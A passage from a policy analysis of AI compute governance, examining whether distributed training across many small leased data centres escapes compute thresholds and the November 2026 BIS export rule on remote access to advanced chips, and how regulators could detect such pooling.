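Rahman argues that distributed training leaves a serious gap in rules based on computing power. The simulation suggests that a developer using only small sites could exceed every training threshold in current or proposed AI laws, though reaching 1e26 FLOP would take about $3.8 billion of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means.

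Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across all their sites. Governments can watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI adds that the internet is too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's later doubts are more about the supply of chips than about the technology for pooling them.

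The argument about ownership is weaker for a state with smuggled chips, because those chips are missing from the records that governments would check. China can also coordinate many owners in ways that an online project cannot. Rahman acknowledges that the extra cost makes distributed training unattractive today but thinks developers may accept it if regulation blocks the alternatives. The proposed remedies also work less well against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not states, and a chip registry with location checks as only moderately effective against states.

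Rahman's largest simulated runs are far beyond anything tested, which gives skeptics a reason to doubt the threat. The simulator relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolates to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 1e26 FLOP very uncertain.

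Much of the disagreement about pooling arises because people have different controls in mind. Pooling directly threatens rules that apply only to large clusters, because it lets a developer do the same work with smaller ones. Export controls mainly limit how many advanced chips a country gets, and pooling makes a shortage worse because it requires more chips for the same training run. By Epoch AI's rule, matching Grok 4's training in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s at one site, 220,000 at five or 290,000 at 20. Pooling does threaten export controls that depend on the size of each lease, such as the one BIS introduced in November 2026.

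Heim and Pilz's position could also become harder to defend if pre-training matters less. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning might remove the need for huge buildings and fibre links that governments can see. Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand reinforcement learning well enough to be sure.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that export controls could focus more on networking equipment inside servers and on the speed of chips' memory. Even when training is spread across sites, the chips within each site need fast links, so bringing back a limit on link speed like the one the United States dropped in 2023 would make newly sold chips less useful for training. The limit would not affect the fast chips that restricted buyers already have.

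## Do export controls count pooled sites as one, and can regulators see them?

US export controls now count some pooled sites as one. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS requires a licence when a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies access to more than about 758 H100s, and it counts the chips at "linked data centers" together. It is unclear whether sites count as linked when unrelated companies run them and only the customer's software connects them. Even if they count as linked, each company may see only its own part of the training run.

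### Why renting was lawful for so long

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert on Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company could therefore rent chips to a customer that was not allowed to buy them.

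The 2023 rule on chips "for" companies based in D:5 countries left unclear whether it covered rentals. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service".

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added a control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. A Chinese company that trained such a model abroad might have needed a licence to bring it home. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

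The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would give BIS clearer power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of the Senate version. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

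### What the new rule requires

The rule, Federal Register document 2026-23529, adds section 744.24 to BIS's regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted buyers access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. A data centre could give restricted buyers access to three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks without triggering the licence requirement, but not four.

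The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence, but it still allows some large training runs. A tenant with 757 H100s at one site could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in just under five months. The same tenant would need about 50 years to supply the 5e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4.

Law firms describe the count differently. WilmerHale describes it as the total access that restricted buyers receive, while an article in the National Law Review (2026) refers to access for "a company". If BIS uses the total, two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit.

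Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. BIS already considers customer screening when deciding on licences for chips for China, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

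The rule also applies after delivery. If an operator starts using its chips to serve restricted buyers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs its authorisation. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run abroad by American companies have no general exemption. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a licence is also needed when an intermediary uses remote access to train models for a company in a D:5 country.

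The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the supplier reports the use to BIS. It excludes systems that generate new content, so it does not cover training a language model.

Data centres that were already serving restricted buyers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would lift. It is therefore uncertain whether an operator that continues an old lease without a licence breaks the law immediately or mainly risks losing its supply of new chips.

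A separate part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. Shipments to recipients based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier reports them monthly. For all other recipients, BIS decides case by case and considers how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

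### BIS's claim that majority use was already restricted

BIS also says the 2023 rule, in section 744.23, already covered some rentals. In its reading, chips are "for" a restricted buyer if that buyer is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". BIS says companies that violated this requirement should report themselves.

Lawyers are sceptical of this claim. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past leases "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access. BIS's conduct also weakens the claim. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

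If BIS is right, some of the largest known leases may have involved violations long before November 2026. DayOne, for example, gets most of its revenue from one customer, though that doesn't show what share of any site's computing that customer uses. A violation would also require that the exporter knew about the arrangement when it shipped the chips.

| Control | What triggers it | Does it matter whether sites are linked? |
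|---|---|---|
| Section 744.24, new | Restricted buyers get access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Yes |
| Section 744.23, as BIS now reads it | A restricted buyer uses more than half of a data centre's computing power | No, as BIS describes it |
| Five-country rule, new | A supplier sends advanced AI chips to or within a listed country | No |

### When are data centres "linked"?

The rule, as quoted by Wiley, describes linked data centres as ones that use networking infrastructure to connect their facilities and "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The National Law Review adds that this covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". Two sites can therefore count as linked without a private cable between them.

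Some pooled sites clearly count as one. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes Virgo, a network Google designed to treat a whole campus of computing facilities as a single system. If Google rented part of such a campus outside the United States to a Chinese company, it would have to count the chips in all the buildings together.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to restricted buyers from the rest. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that operators can't necessarily judge each facility on its own. Both seem to address mainly one company with several sites, and a customer that joins sites belonging to different companies is a harder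 case.

### Ten leases of 500 H100s

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators outside the United States and uses all of them to train one model with DiLoCo. Each lease provides 7.9 million TPP, about two-thirds of the limit, so no operator would need a licence for its lease under section 744.24 if it served no other restricted buyers. Any two sites together would exceed the limit, and all ten provide 79 million TPP.

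At 40% utilisation, the ten sites could supply about 1.5e25 FLOP in 90 days. After the loss Epoch AI's rule predicts for ten sites, this would equal about 1e25 FLOP at one site, three times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That would be far more useful computing than the limit allows at one site, so it matters a great deal whether the sites count as linked.

Much of the quoted definition fits this run. The sites exchange updates over a network, and each holds a copy of the same model, which is a fairly literal form of replicating data. If the customer gives slower sites less text, it is also balancing their workloads. The sites train separately most of the time, but they produce a single model, so it is reasonable to call them a unified whole.

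The quoted words set no minimum connection speed or exchange frequency, so sites that merge the model once an hour could count as linked, just as sites that exchange data every second would. Low-communication training reduces the traffic between sites without clearly changing their legal status.

The best argument that the sites are not linked is that the definition describes data centres and their infrastructure, but only the tenant's software connects these sites. The ten operators share no resources. Nearly every data centre also has an internet connection, so "linked" would mean little if an ordinary connection were enough.

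Still, BIS wrote the definition to cover digital links, and the quoted part does not require a common owner. It would also be odd if a customer could avoid the limit by using more landlords. BIS therefore has a reasonable case for counting the ten sites together, especially against someone who planned the leases as a group, but a much weaker one against an operator that knew of only one lease. BIS could settle the matter in guidance or a revised rule, and it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

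The answer might also depend on the customer's software. If the company used the same 5,000 chips for ten separate experiments, the sites would hardly be a unified whole, and the leases would probably stay under the limit. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, because the sites would all receive the same model but would not need to exchange anything with each other.

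Some of the operators could need a licence even if BIS treats every site separately. On BIS's reading, the 2023 rule requires one when an operator gives a tenant more than half of its computing power, as an operator with 900 H100s would by renting out 500 of them to one tenant. An operator with 5,000 H100s could sign the same lease without reaching 50%.

A small foreign site could also be pooled with chips inside China. Suppose a company joins 100 rented H100s in Malaysia to its own cluster of 10,000 in Shanghai. If BIS counted both sites together, the Malaysian operator would need a licence to lease only 13 servers. But the limit applies to computing that data centres provide to restricted buyers, and it is unclear whether that includes chips the buyer already owns.

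### Who could see the run?

Only the customer would be certain to know about all ten leases. Each operator would know how many chips it was renting out and who its customer claimed to be, and could see how much data left the building. Large transfers to other data centres at regular intervals might suggest that the customer was training across sites, but backups can produce similar traffic. If the customer encrypts the transfers, the operator can't read their contents by watching the network.

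An operator can ask its customer whether it is using chips elsewhere. The published summaries of the rule describe checks on who owns the customer, not on its other leases, but WilmerHale thinks that counting linked data centres calls for more extensive checks. An operator that asks and gets a false answer would probably lack the knowledge needed for a violation, unless it had other reasons for suspicion. An operator that noticed signs of a larger training run and didn't ask would have a weaker defence.

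The customer might still be liable, because US export law also forbids causing or helping with a violation. Enforcing this law against a company in China would be difficult, although BIS could add the company to the Entity List.

A chip supplier sees more than an operator does. If all ten operators bought from the same supplier, it could compare their customer records and notice the same tenant in all ten, provided the records were up to date and named the tenant correctly. A tenant could also sign its leases after the suppliers had delivered the chips. The operators should then recognise that a change of use may need authorisation, but each would still know only about its own share.

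BIS could compare information from different suppliers, but it doesn't routinely receive a list of leases below the limit. The monthly reports for the five countries cover shipments to recipients based in the United States. They list the parties, the product, the quantity and any additional end users. Those end users might include a tenant known at the time of shipment, but not one that arrives later.

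Physical signs are unlikely to help regulators find sites this small. Running 758 leased H100s takes about one megawatt of power. According to the National Law Review, BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Investigators can track the giant sites in Johor through satellite images, but 500 H100s fit in 63 servers and could be in any commercial data centre.

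BIS also has few people to check what suppliers and operators tell it. It reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. Its budget for all export controls that year was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers Company-1 ordered in the Super Micro case. The new rule gives BIS more licence applications to review, for existing leases and for shipments to five more countries.

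BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. So BIS may have to enforce a rule that its own leaders did not especially want.

### Checking where a chip is

Regulators could also check where chips are by exchanging messages with them. In one common design, a trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away.

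Timing a chip's reply to a server is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. The Malaysian state of Johor is next to Singapore, while the nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in under 20 milliseconds, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland. A slower reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

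The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have made such checks compulsory. In its original form, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. It also required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre operators can install to monitor their chips, including their location.

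Location checks could have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, because an empty server case with a convincing label can fool an inspector but can't sign a message with the missing chip's key. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would know where to start looking, although the chip might be broken or switched off rather than smuggled.

The same location checks that address smuggling would reveal almost nothing about the ten leases, because every chip would be in the right data centre. To detect the pooled run, BIS would need to know who was using the chips and whether the sites were being used to train the same model.

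### Chips beyond the rule's reach

The rule does little about chips already in China. The United States still claims legal control over smuggled American chips there, but it can't inspect Chinese data centres without Beijing's cooperation. A licence requirement matters much less to an owner who bought on the black market than to an operator in Malaysia that hopes to buy more Nvidia chips. If the Chinese state pooled smuggled chips within China, section 744.24 would give BIS no practical way to stop it.

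The rule's text also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip there has not left the country and the regulations define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change within a foreign country. If all ten operators in the example had their data centres in the United States, none would need a licence under section 744.24, even if their sites were plainly linked.

The Remote Access Security Act might fill this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to bring certain kinds of foreign access to computers in the United States under export controls. American authorities could at least get evidence much more easily from a domestic provider than from a foreign one.

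### Is the rule lawful, and is it worth the cost?

Critics argue that BIS is regulating a service, although Congress gave it power over exports. BIS told companies for years that renting out computing power was not an export and then supported a bill to change that. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

BIS's defenders can argue that section 744.24 controls hardware according to its use, as catch-all controls do for goods meant for weapons programmes. This is convincing for new shipments, but less so for chips that have been in Malaysia for two years, when only the remote user changes. Even then, BIS's regulations offer some support, because they define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use.

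A company challenging the rule might struggle in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for reviewing an agency's decisions. The company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under that law. No court had publicly ruled on the November rule by early December 2026.

The commercial objection to restrictions on renting is that they will hurt American companies too. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act and another bill would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as in hostile countries. The new rule also imposes costs on data centres with no Chinese customers, because they have to show their suppliers how they screen customers.

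Supporters answer that the older controls are easy to get around without such a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. Asian rental prices have fallen only slightly, which suggests that the industry as a whole is losing little so far, though smaller operators may find it harder to replace a large tenant or pay for lawyers.

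Suppliers may end up restricting small leases more than BIS does. They have reportedly pressed cloud companies to drop all Chinese customers. If that becomes common, a Chinese company will struggle to find ten operators willing to rent it 500 H100s each, whether or not BIS would count their sites as one.
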